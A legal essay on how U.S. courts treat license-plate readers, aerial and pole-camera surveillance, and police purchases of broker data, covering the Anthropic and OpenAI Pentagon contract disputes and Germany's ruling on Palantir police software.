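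A description may also fit the wrong car. After a Dodge Durango killed three people on a Florida highway in October 2025, investigators searched Flock's network and found a black Durango nearby that belonged to Lindsey Isaacs. The camera had recorded her car correctly, but the investigators wrongly concluded that it was the Durango they were looking for. According to the R Street Institute, she spent 13 days in jail before other investigators noticed that the car she had been driving had no scratches.

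### A plane over Baltimore

The Fourth Circuit came close to making deduction the test of a search in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). In 2020, a company flew planes over Baltimore for the police and photographed about 90% of the city once a second during daylight. Each person appeared as a single dot, so analysts couldn't recognize faces. But they could follow a dot to and from a crime scene, see which building it came from, and check street cameras and plate readers along its route.

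The full court held by eight votes to seven that the police conducted a search when they accessed this data, because the program let them "deduce from the whole of individuals' movements". The city had argued that nobody could follow a dot for days because darkness interrupted the record every evening. The majority answered that people's regular habits would help analysts connect one day's movements to the next and identify the person.

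This reasoning helps anyone who objects to an inference, because the images themselves showed almost nothing about anyone. But the police had a nearly continuous daytime record of everyone outdoors. The woman's posts are a much less complete record, and she chose what to put in them.

### Cameras on utility poles

A camera fixed on a house records one place for a long time. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), officers investigating a methamphetamine ring used cameras on utility poles to watch the outside of Travis Tuggle's home for about 18 months. The Seventh Circuit held that this was not a search, because anyone in the street could see the front of the house and the cameras did not follow Tuggle when he left, so they captured only part of his life. But the judges were uneasy about the result. They warned that surveillance equipment was spreading and improving, doubted that existing law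 would protect privacy much longer, and invited the Supreme Court or Congress to act.

In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), the First Circuit split three to three on whether agents had conducted a search by recording the front of a Massachusetts house for eight months. All six judges allowed the evidence. The three who considered the recording a search relied on *Carpenter*, reasoning that no neighbor could realistically have watched the house for that long or produced a searchable record of everything that happened there. The other three replied that the ruling in *Carpenter* expressly did not extend to ordinary security cameras.

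Other judges have suggested that AI could change the answer. The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal appeals court that allowed pole-camera footage but expressed concern about combining such cameras with facial recognition, automated tracking or AI "to build a far more comprehensive portrait of an individual's life". It also quotes a trial judge who thought that linking plate readers to larger networks or adding AI could at some point violate *Carpenter*, and who asked when that would happen.

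Courts may find it hard to act on these warnings. An officer with 18 months of footage of a home will probably watch only a few dates, while software could review all of it, identify each visitor by face and estimate who sleeps there. Since that analysis can't turn the earlier recording into a search, a court would have to treat the analysis itself as a separate search, as in *Hasbajrami*.

### How plate-reader challenges failed

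In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), police tracked a suspected drug dealer with four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod. The highest court in Massachusetts found that this was not a search. But it said, without specifying a number, that historical records from enough cameras in enough locations would invade a reasonable expectation of privacy.

Marco Island, Florida, shows why the number of cameras alone is a poor measure of how much they reveal. In 2021, the city put plate readers at the three bridges to the mainland. These three cameras record every car that enters or leaves the island, so they show when residents are away, though not where they go on the mainland. Thirty cameras scattered around Miami might show less about any one household. The Cato Institute reports that Marco Island keeps the records for three years. Residents argued in *Schemel v. City of Marco Island* (2025)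 that the city was recording their movements illegally, but the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed their case.

Judge Martha Pacold dismissed a challenge to the Illinois State Police's network of license plate readers. She reasoned that license plates are clearly visible on every registered vehicle, so using the readers "does not trigger Fourth Amendment scrutiny", according to NPR Illinois' *Lawsuit challenging Illinois State Police use of license plate readers dismissed* (2025). She allowed that the answer could be different if the use of the technology changed.

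Two cases have challenged the use of Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, which has more than 170 of them. In *Commonwealth v. Church*, a state trial judge suppressed Flock evidence because the police had no warrant. The Virginia Court of Appeals reversed in October 2025, reasoning that the system "simply took pictures" of the car on public streets, according to Flock Safety's *Flock Applauds Virginia Court of Appeals Ruling Affirming Constitutionality of LPR Cameras*. In a separate federal lawsuit against the city, two residents survived a motion to dismiss in February 2025, a result that EPIC's *Vehicle Fingerprinting Through Pervasive Camera Surveillance Likely Violates Fourth Amendment, Court Finds* (2025) called a decisive victory.

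The plaintiffs in *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026) lost in January 2026, when the judge ruled on the evidence. He reasoned that the cameras photograph cars at fixed points on public roads and do not track drivers constantly, so they do not capture "the whole" of anyone's movements in *Carpenter*'s sense. Norfolk is in the Fourth Circuit, so he had to apply a rule from a case in which planes followed people across nearly a whole city. The difference between a continuous path and a series of points is real, but it is smaller when software can work out what happened between the points.

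Washington's courts make a similar distinction. The state's supreme court held in *Muhammad* that real-time phone tracking is always a search. But in January 2026, its court of appeals decided in *State v. Simonson* that an image from a fixed plate reader is not a search under the federal or state constitution, according to Flock Safety's *Washington Court of Appeals Upholds Automated License Plate Readers as Constitutional* (2026).

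Some judges found the question harder than these results suggest. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, which concerned a warrantless search of plate-reader databases in a robbery investigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult". A ruling from the same district, excerpted in *N.D.Ohio: ALPR does not equate with CSLI*, listed the number of sightings in earlier cases. The judge called the evidence in this case a "qualitative leap forward" that put such evidence at risk if obtained without a warrant, but still refused to suppress it.

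### A month of driving in Oklahoma

In May 2026, Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County sheriff's deputy, was parked beside a highway when an SUV with California plates went by. According to Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a police Flock search was unconstitutional mass surveillance*, he followed it only because of the plates and searched for it in Flock's database. When prompted for a reason, he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation", although the libertarian magazine *Reason* notes that at the time he knew only where the car was registered.

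The database returned more than 50 sightings over a month in several states. They showed a short trip from Oklahoma to the California-Arizona border and back. Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for a traffic violation and told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. She refused to let him search the car, so he held her until a police dog arrived. Officers then found 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

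On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill ruled that the stop was lawful but that Alaniz violated the Fourth Amendment by extending it and by searching the Flock database without a warrant. She suppressed everything the police obtained after the database search began. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*. Governments had used *Knotts* to argue that nobody has privacy on a public road. Hill answered that "[c]ell phones also move in public places where people can see you", yet the Supreme Court had still protected their records. She thought the search was approaching the "dragnet-type" practices that *Knotts* had left undecided.

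Hill accepted that Flock's records are less detailed than a phone's. She was more concerned that the system collects information on every passing car and gives it to officers whenever they ask. People might expect a friend to mention seeing their car near a store, she wrote, but they would not expect a stranger to follow them for 30 days and present "a detailed log of every place your vehicle has been". Her reasoning resembles Judge Ginsburg's argument in *Maynard* that a stranger is unlikely to observe all of someone's movements, combined with the *Chatrie* majority's concern about what officers can look up.

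Her description was an exaggeration, because 50 sightings in a month are fewer than two a day and cannot show every place a car has been. But Alaniz needed only the two ends of the trip and the time between them to deduce a drug run, and the discovery of drugs confirmed his deduction. As in *Naperville*, Hill treated the government's act of getting the data as the search, not the deduction drawn from it. The Seventh Circuit had found the search in *Naperville* reasonable, but Hill held this one unconstitutional.

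### Other judges disagree

Three other federal courts in Oklahoma had already reached the opposite conclusion. Judge Virginia Phillips in California had too, in *United States v. Riley* (2026), which is unrelated to the 1989 helicopter case. Kerr's Reason post *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) calls *Riley* the first ruling on the question after *Chatrie* that he knew of. Police investigating two kidnappings had searched the Flock records of two cities and obtained four photographs of the defendant's car from each. The court accepted that police could infer some of his route. But it found that they could not reconstruct a "detailed log" of his movements, even with information from other sources, and that the photographs did not reveal his family, politics, religion or sex life.

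In November, a defendant in Alabama asked Judge Bill Lewis to follow Hill. Lewis found her reasoning unpersuasive, Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. He relied on *Knotts* for the rule that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from place to place. In his view, Flock provides "a snapshot" of a car at a particular moment and collects little information. Hill had also worried that growing networks could resemble "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". Lewis replied that he "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities".

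Lewis was right that a trial judge should decide a case on its evidence. But the *Kyllo* majority took account of future equipment, and plate readers already do more than take snapshots. AI search by description and shared databases were in use when he ruled, so Hill could have considered them without predicting the future.

Judges on both sides use the same precedents but disagree about how to compare a plate-reader database with the records in *Chatrie*. Phillips asked whether the photographs came close to an "all-encompassing record", and they did not. Hill compared what police can do with the two systems, since officers can look up almost any driver's past movements at no cost and without having suspected anyone beforehand. Hill's comparison fits *Chatrie* better, because the Supreme Court found a search even though police had taken only two hours of data. But Phillips has the better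 argument on coverage, because Google's database tracked its users far more closely than plate readers track drivers, both indoors and out.

### Is the tide turning?

In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026), law professor Tokson argues that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. He also reports that more than 80 cities have canceled or declined to renew contracts for license plate readers, after protests and numerous cases of officers using the systems to stalk women. Defenders answer that the readers can reduce car theft and help solve other crimes. Canceled contracts are not legal precedent, but they could matter to a judge who applies the *Katz* test empirically, because they are some evidence of what surveillance people will not accept.

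Most of the rulings still favor the police. By October 2025, Flock Safety counted two federal appeals courts, 20 federal trial courts and four state appellate courts on its side. The company has an interest in a high count, but Jacob Sullum, writing in Reason, also describes the challenges as almost uniformly unsuccessful. The day after Hill ruled, a California judge dismissed a suit claiming that San Jose's network violated the state constitution.

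*Chatrie* makes the older rulings a weaker guide, since many of them compared a few sightings with 127 days of phone records. Kerr, who had supported the government in that case, thinks there is good reason to expect courts to reconsider plate readers because of the decision. But Hill's ruling is one trial judge's decision, and Phillips and Lewis both knew about *Chatrie* when they ruled the other way. For now, a driver who challenges a plate-reader search will probably lose.

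Appeals courts may soon change that. The case furthest along is *United States v. Slaybaugh*, which the Eleventh Circuit heard on July 29 and had not decided by mid-September. Lewis was also the trial judge in that case, so the ruling could settle whether his approach was right. Georgia and 15 other states filed a brief supporting the government. The Norfolk residents have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which will have to decide how far its Baltimore ruling extends to cameras on the ground. The Illinois plaintiffs are before the Seventh Circuit, which decided *Tuggle* (Liberty Justice Center, *Appellants' Reply Brief*). In Texas, a man whom police connected to five armed robberies raised the issue in an October appeal (Jones, 2026, *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*). Oklahoma authorities had not said by October 7 whether they would appeal Hill's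 decision, though Flock expected them to.

### Cameras, time or deduction

Judges have given reasons based on the number of cameras, the length of time and what the police could deduce, but none of these explains all the results. The number of sightings doesn't either:

| Case | Sightings of the defendant's car | Search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Martin* (2024) | 3 | No |
| *Riley* (2026) | 8 | No |
| *Brown* (2021) | About 24 in ten weeks | No |
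| *Kyle* (2026) | More than 50 in a month | Yes |
| *Bowers* (2021) | 106 in four and a half months | No |

Kyle's car appeared about 12 times a week, compared with five or six for Bowers's, so Hill did have the densest record, but her reasoning doesn't depend on that rate. *Martin* also shows how much the count depends on what a judge includes. According to the Ohio ruling, one query in *Martin* returned 2,500 results, the system's maximum, while Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough* (2024) describes a decision based on three. The court counted sightings of Martin's car and gave little weight to sightings of other cars.

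Most judges focus on how complete a record of someone's movements the police could obtain. The number of cameras and the length of time covered both affect this. Deduction matters in these cases mainly as a way to fill gaps in the route. The Fourth Circuit thought analysts could do this in Baltimore, while Phillips thought police could not do it in *Riley*.

A very incomplete record can still reveal something intimate. Suppose two plate readers stand on either side of a prenatal clinic, four minutes' drive apart. On most days a woman's car passes both in four minutes, but on some Tuesdays it takes 50. These longer gaps occur every four weeks for several months, then every two weeks, then weekly, which is a common schedule for prenatal appointments. Fourteen visits would produce only 28 sightings in about seven months, or less than one a week, and no camera would have photographed her car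 at the clinic. Other businesses on the road could explain a single gap, but few would explain the whole sequence.

Under the reasoning in *Riley*, she would probably lose, because the records fall far short of a full account of her movements. She would have a better chance under Hill's reasoning, since the police could catalog her movements over a long period and use them for any purpose. A rule on how long police may keep the data might protect her more reliably than either approach. The Washington city in the public-records case deleted its images after 30 days, so its police could not have seen the appointments becoming more frequent unless they had saved earlier results. Marco Island's three years of records would cover the whole pregnancy.

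In May 2025, Texas authorities used a plate-reader network to search 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who they said had ended her own pregnancy. According to Sanders, the sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that officers wanted to get her to a hospital. The officers already knew about the abortion and used the cameras to look for her, but the same cameras could also help police infer from where a woman drives whether she is pregnant.

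The outcome may then depend on evidence about the software. Phillips stressed that nothing in the record showed that officers could reconstruct the defendant's full route or learn about his private life from eight photographs. If the woman's lawyer said only that an algorithm might deduce a pregnancy, Lewis would call that speculation. An expert who ran a model on the actual plate records and showed how often it was right could support a finding about what the police can learn now.

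## Public posts and data bought from brokers

The reasoning that protected Carpenter and Chatrie is harder to apply to public posts and purchased data, because nobody compels the disclosure. Drivers have to display their plates, and phone users can hardly avoid creating location records, but the woman whose posts the police fed to a language model chose to write them for strangers to read. The police can also buy data about her from companies willing to sell it.

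### Posts that anyone may read

The rule that people have no protection for what they knowingly expose to the public applies most strongly to public posts. Judges who limited the rule in other cases relied on facts that are missing here. Ginsburg thought no stranger would follow Jones for a month, but a single follower may read everything the woman posts. Roberts stressed that a phone creates location records without its owner doing anything, but the woman wrote her posts herself.

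Even limiting a post to friends may not keep it private from the police. In *United States v. Meregildo* (2012), a federal trial judge in New York held that a man lost any reasonable expectation of privacy in Facebook posts he had shared with friends when one of those friends let investigators see them.

Public records show which monitoring software the agencies have bought more clearly than what they use it to look for. Resch reports in *Surveillance for Sale* that the FBI contracted in 2022 for thousands of licenses for a Babel Street platform that searches social media and other open sources. Motherboard reported in 2023 that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a Babel Street tool that let an officer enter a traveler's name or email address and get back social media posts, employment history and advertising identifiers. According to Axios, the State Department planned in March 2025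 to use AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas. None of these reports establishes that an agency has predicted a trait as private as a pregnancy, but judging from a student's posts whether he supports Hamas is also an inference, and he could lose his visa if it is wrong.

### What the First Amendment adds

The First Amendment, which protects speech, religion and association, restricts the government's reasons for acting, so it can apply even when the police have not searched anyone. Suppose a police department used a model to list people whose posts criticize the mayor, then stopped their cars for minor traffic offenses. The department would violate the First Amendment even though every post was public.

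Challenging the monitoring itself is harder. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued the Army for keeping files on lawful protests, compiled largely from newspapers and public meetings. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 because they complained only that the files discouraged people from speaking, without showing a specific harm or threat of harm. People the government singles out have a better chance. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), the Third Circuit let Muslims sue over police surveillance of their mosques, shops and student groups because they alleged that officers had targeted them for their religion, and unequal treatment is itself an injury. Three labor unions that sued in October 2025 over the State Department's monitoring have tried to show a concrete effect by pointing to members who deleted posts or stopped writing them.

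The woman would get little help from these cases, because pregnancy is not an opinion and a department that analyzed every woman's posts would not have picked her for her views. Her best argument might be sex discrimination, which falls under a different part of the Constitution.

The First Amendment is more relevant to deanonymization. The Supreme Court protected anonymous pamphlets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and many state courts make a plaintiff show that a claim has some merit before using a subpoena to unmask an online critic. But courts can apply that test only when someone needs a subpoena to get the name from a website. If a model can identify the writer from the posts, nobody needs the subpoena, and no judge considers whether the unmasking was justified.

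The Privacy Act of 1974 adds a little protection by barring federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. The Act makes exceptions if a statute or the person authorizes the record, or if it is relevant to authorized law enforcement. A file of someone's political posts could violate the Act, but the law enforcement exception is broad, and the Act doesn't cover local police.

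### From a weather app to a federal agency

Data brokers, which collect and sell personal data, get much of their location data from phone apps. Resch describes two ways they do this. A broker may pay an app's developer to include a software development kit, a small piece of code that can send the broker the phone's location, sometimes even when the app is not open. Brokers can also get the data through real-time bidding, the automated auction that decides which ad a user sees. Before the ad appears, the system may send potential buyers the phone's advertising ID, its coordinates and the name of the app. Companies that lose the auction can still keep the data. CBP has acknowledged that some of the location data it bought came from these auctions.

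Larger companies combine data from many suppliers. One of these companies, Gravy Analytics, owned Venntel, which sold location data to agencies including CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The records carry an advertising ID instead of a name, but a phone's movements can often reveal its owner, as with the unnamed location records in *Chatrie*.

*Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) describes a 2018 case in which ICE noticed in Venntel's data that phones were crossing the Mexican border at a closed Kentucky Fried Chicken restaurant in San Luis, Arizona, and deduced that there was a tunnel. ICE told the local police, who stopped the restaurant owner's car for a supposed equipment violation and found drugs. The police left the phone data out of their records.

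The other case shows how bought data can expose an innocent person. Missouri police investigating the murder of a snake breeder picked out a phone that had been at his home and traced its movements over the previous month. It belonged to the babysitter, who had nothing to do with the killing. In a similar investigation, the same police force got an average of 263 location points a day for one phone, about two and a half times as many as investigators had for Carpenter.

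Brokers also sell records of web browsing, health and dating. According to a report for the Director of National Intelligence that Tokson quotes, commercially available data now covers "nearly everyone" in detail that once required wiretaps or physical surveillance. Some brokers draw the inferences themselves. In a 2014 study of the industry, the Federal Trade Commission found marketing categories such as "Expectant Parent". A police department could therefore buy a prediction that the woman is pregnant instead of making one. The Fourth Amendment does not restrain the broker, and the police would not have run a model themselves. In *From Data to Decisions*, Tanner (2026) proposes treating the government's acquisition of such outputs as a search.

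### Is buying data a search?

The government's argument is that buying data compels no one to hand it over. Investigators used a court order against Carpenter's phone companies and a warrant against Google, but a broker sells willingly. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective bought two magazines at an adult bookstore, and the Supreme Court held that he had neither searched nor seized anything. Kerr argued in a 2021 paper that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to government purchases of data either, at least under the circumstances of the time.

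Several agencies have taken this position. According to Tokson, the Defense Intelligence Agency does not believe it needs a warrant to buy or use commercially available data. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service concluded that *Carpenter* did not protect app data because users disclose it voluntarily, but a Treasury Department watchdog doubted that the purchases were legal. FedScoop (2026) reports that in March 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel told a Senate committee under oath that the bureau buys "commercially available information that's consistent with the Constitution" and with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. According to Lawfare, his predecessor, Christopher Wray, had said in 2023 that the FBI had once used commercial location data in a pilot program and had no plans to do so again. Patel did not explain the legal reasoning behind his answer, and Laperruque (2026) points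 out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that the purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment.

TechSpot reports that Senator Tom Cotton, the committee's chair, defended the FBI by saying that the "key words are commercially available". Tokson disputes that description. Companies that sell tools for tracking individual phones usually sell only to governments, at prices from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Advertisers buy the data in large blocks without names. The comparison with a bookstore is weak because a member of the public can't buy a month of a neighbor's location data.

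Tokson also argues that it should not matter if some companies can buy the data. In *Bond*, the Fourth Amendment protected the bag even though other passengers could have squeezed it. Payment also cannot make an unlawful method lawful. If the police hired a contractor to take infrared pictures of the inside of a house, they would still have conducted a search.

The infrared example is of limited help because the contractor would be acting for the police, while a broker collects data for its own business before any agency asks. Resch quotes a closer comparison by Laperruque, in which the police pay a landlord $100 for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Chapman v. United States* (1961) that a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home. But the Court allows consent from someone who shares control of the property, such as a roommate. The government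 would argue that a broker controls its database even more fully than a roommate controls an apartment.

The best reply comes from *Carpenter*, where the phone companies also controlled their own databases. The Court held that customers still had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the records. It was protecting them from what the government could learn, and the government learns the same things when it buys the data. In *Chatrie*, the Court said the search happens when the police "acquire" the data, a word that covers buying as well as demanding. Its concern about an "all-encompassing database" applies even more strongly to a purchase, because Google searched its own files and gave the police a spreadsheet, whereas an agency with a subscription can often look up phones itself, as many times as it likes.

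Users have not clearly agreed to the sale of their location data either. Tokson notes that apps' requests for permission to use someone's location typically do not mention selling it. Vague prompts similarly led Kagan to doubt whether Google's users had made a real choice. Under Gorsuch's property approach, however, users would probably have a weaker claim than Chatrie, because they cannot see, edit or delete a broker's copy of their data.

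Resch found no court that had directly decided whether buying location data is a search. The closest decision may be *United States v. Diggs* (2019), a robbery case in a federal trial court in Illinois. According to Midpage's summary, an employee of the business that had sold and serviced a suspect's Lexus gave a detective the password to its GPS account, and the detective downloaded about a month of the car's movements. The court held that this was a search even though the company cooperated willingly. The detective didn't pay for the data, but it is hard to see why paying the employee would have made the detective's conduct more acceptable.

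*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* would support a ruling against purchases only for location records and perhaps similar ones. If the third-party doctrine would have let the police demand records of the woman's card payments without a warrant, they can presumably buy them too.

### The bills in Congress

A gap in the statute Patel mentioned helps explain the trade. The Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, generally bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. But it allows them to give many of the same records to other private companies, and it generally does not stop a broker from selling those records to an agency.

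The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close this gap by barring such purchases, so agencies would need a warrant or other legal process. The House passed it 219 to 199 in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, but the Senate rejected the same reform as an amendment to another bill. The House version exempted data that people had voluntarily made public, so it would not have covered the woman's posts.

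Its supporters have since tied it to Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications and then query them for Americans' messages. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2026, would extend Section 702 for four years and ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. POGO, a watchdog group, says the SAFE Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee, would also address such purchases. Congress has passed neither. One reason for the link to Section 702, according to the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), is that the surveillance and communications statutes are so closely connected that they share technical definitions. The link also gives reformers leverage they otherwise mostly lack, because the government badly wants Section 702 back.

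Since Section 702 lapsed in June, collection has continued under an annual certification. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that intelligence leaders asked Congress in November to restore the law, and that some members hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected on November 12, asking that agencies get a court order before searching for Americans' communications and stop buying data from brokers. Negotiators had not settled the question by November 18. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the new Democratic majority would probably reform the program, which gives supporters of a simple extension a reason to hurry.

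The FBI's searches of intercepted messages for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the 2025 figure was about a third higher than the year before. These figures don't include the FBI's purchases from brokers, which would remain legal if Congress renewed Section 702 without changes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a contract dispute concerned what AI can do with lawfully bought data. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in fall 2025 that Anthropic drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave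 up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He explained the point publicly on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Under current law, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can then combine this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full portrait of anyone, automatically and for huge numbers of people. This argument applies the mosaic theory to purchased data, but Amodei did not claim that the practice was already unconstitutional, because he thought it was legal and that the law had not caught up.

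The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the department had no interest in using AI for "mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on access for "every LAWFUL purpose" and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Parnell's assurance doesn't answer Amodei. Laperruque notes that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting communications, not searching what it already holds. An official who uses the word that way can sincerely call mass surveillance illegal and still have a model build profiles from data the government has bought. A promise to follow the law adds no protection beyond the law itself, and no court has held that analyzing bought data is a search.

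Hegseth had a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier that can forbid lawful uses has some power over public policy. The Pentagon could have addressed this by choosing another supplier. Instead, on February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk.

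OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the next day. The first version restricted monitoring of Americans' "private information", but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on March 2. The clause, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new contract.

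Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have also accepted terms allowing any lawful purpose, Fortune (2026) reports. Google's contract has weaker wording against domestic mass surveillance than OpenAI's. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" such surveillance without appropriate human involvement, and Google must adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the company cannot veto lawful government decisions.

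| Company | Limit on domestic surveillance | How the company could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No mass surveillance of Americans | By contract only; it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts |
| OpenAI | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | It runs safety software in the cloud, has cleared staff involved, and can end the contract |
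| Google | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance, with a qualification about human involvement | It has no veto and must adjust filters on request |

Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier, but found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different statute. The majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under that statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the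 case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the judges would probably grant it. Both cases concern how the government treated a supplier, so neither will decide whether it may use AI to analyze bought data.

### What a contract can do that the Fourth Amendment does not

A contract can regulate the deduction directly. The government can agree not to use a model to profile Americans, even from data that anyone may read, and the parties don't have to decide whether it sensed anything, entered anywhere or collected too many records. OpenAI's clause expressly covers the "use" of bought data as well as its purchase, and no court has yet read the Fourth Amendment to do the same. The parties can also agree on such a term in days, much faster than courts can settle a rule.

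But the wording leaves room for evasion. Laperruque points to the words "deliberate" and "intentionally", because agencies often describe the collection of Americans' data as incidental. In his example, the military bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans. The military could still say it was not deliberately tracking any of them. He also asks whether sorting through data the government already has would count as "tracking" or "monitoring". In ordinary English it often would, but the contract gives no public definition.

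Enforcement is difficult even when the wording is clear. Anthropic had a firm prohibition but could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed it. OpenAI can observe more because it runs the models on its own cloud, though a filter can check only the requests that pass through it. A spreadsheet of movements might not show that it came from a broker or that the people in it were American, so a person or model asked to summarize it might not detect either fact. If OpenAI discovered a violation, its stated remedy is to end the contract, and it would then lose the revenue.

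The woman could do nothing under any of these contracts because she is not a party to them. She would probably never learn of a violation, and could not use one to keep evidence out of a trial. The Pentagon contracts would not bind her local police. A police department whose supplier refused to predict pregnancies could switch to another company or download an open-weight model. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, welcomed his company's revised clause but thought that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

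## Laws that regulate the inference itself

Some legal systems regulate the analysis or its result instead of leaving it to contracts. Germany's constitution limits how the police may analyze data they already hold, European Union law treats data as sensitive if someone could deduce a sensitive fact from them, and several American states regulate companies' inferences. The woman whose posts the police fed to a language model would have her best case in Germany.

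### The German judgment on police software

In 2017, the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir that links separate police databases so that officers can search them together. The state's version, hessenDATA, drew automatically on three police databases and also used phone connection records, data from seized phones and internal police messages. In 2018, Hesse passed a law to authorize it, arguing that a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU had shown how badly information flowed between police systems. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access, and the police used the software in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these, they were trying to prevent future crimes rather than avert a danger that had already arisen. Hamburg had copied the law but never used it.

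Eleven people challenged the two laws. On February 16, 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in *Automated data analysis* that running such software interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data it processes. This right gives people some control over how the state uses information about them. German judges derive it from the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality.

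The judges gave two reasons for treating analysis as an interference separate from collection. One is purpose limitation, which requires the state to justify using data for a new purpose, such as when police use the name and address a burglary victim gave them for something other than investigating the burglary. For data from intrusive surveillance, the test is whether the police could lawfully collect the data again for the new purpose by equally intrusive means.

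The other reason is that analysis can produce knowledge that none of the databases contained. The judges accepted that police have always combined facts from different sources. But purpose limitation dates from a time when people did the reading, and the work involved limited how much the police could learn. The software is meant to remove that limit. The judges considered this aim legitimate, but thought it created new risks and needed its own justification. Justice Alito reasoned similarly in *Jones* about the effort needed to follow a car. The German judges applied the idea to data the police already held lawfully, which few American decisions apart from *Hasbajrami* have done.

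The interference isn't equally serious every time. Its weight depends partly on the data, including how much there is, where it came from and whether it concerns suspects or also witnesses and victims. It also depends on the method. Checking a name against a list is a minor interference. An open-ended search for statistical patterns is more serious, and so is software that evaluates individuals or that nobody can check for errors. The more serious the interference, the stronger the grounds the police need:

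| What the analysis can do | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Build profiles of people's movements, behavior or relationships, or expose uninvolved people to investigation | An identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life or national security |
| Intrude less, because the law restricts the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable importance, or the aim of protecting something especially important |
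| Reveal no more about people than officers could realistically have found by hand, or only identify dangerous places | Respect for purpose limitation, which still rules out analysis without any grounds |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts, and general experience is not enough. The facts must show what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and point to people the police can identify well enough to target.

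Both laws failed because they barely limited the data or the methods and still let the police run the software before any such danger existed. The judges struck down Hamburg's provision at once but let Hesse keep using its own until September 30, 2023, under strict conditions, including a written explanation for each use. The power to use the software against an existing danger survived because the complainants had not properly challenged it.

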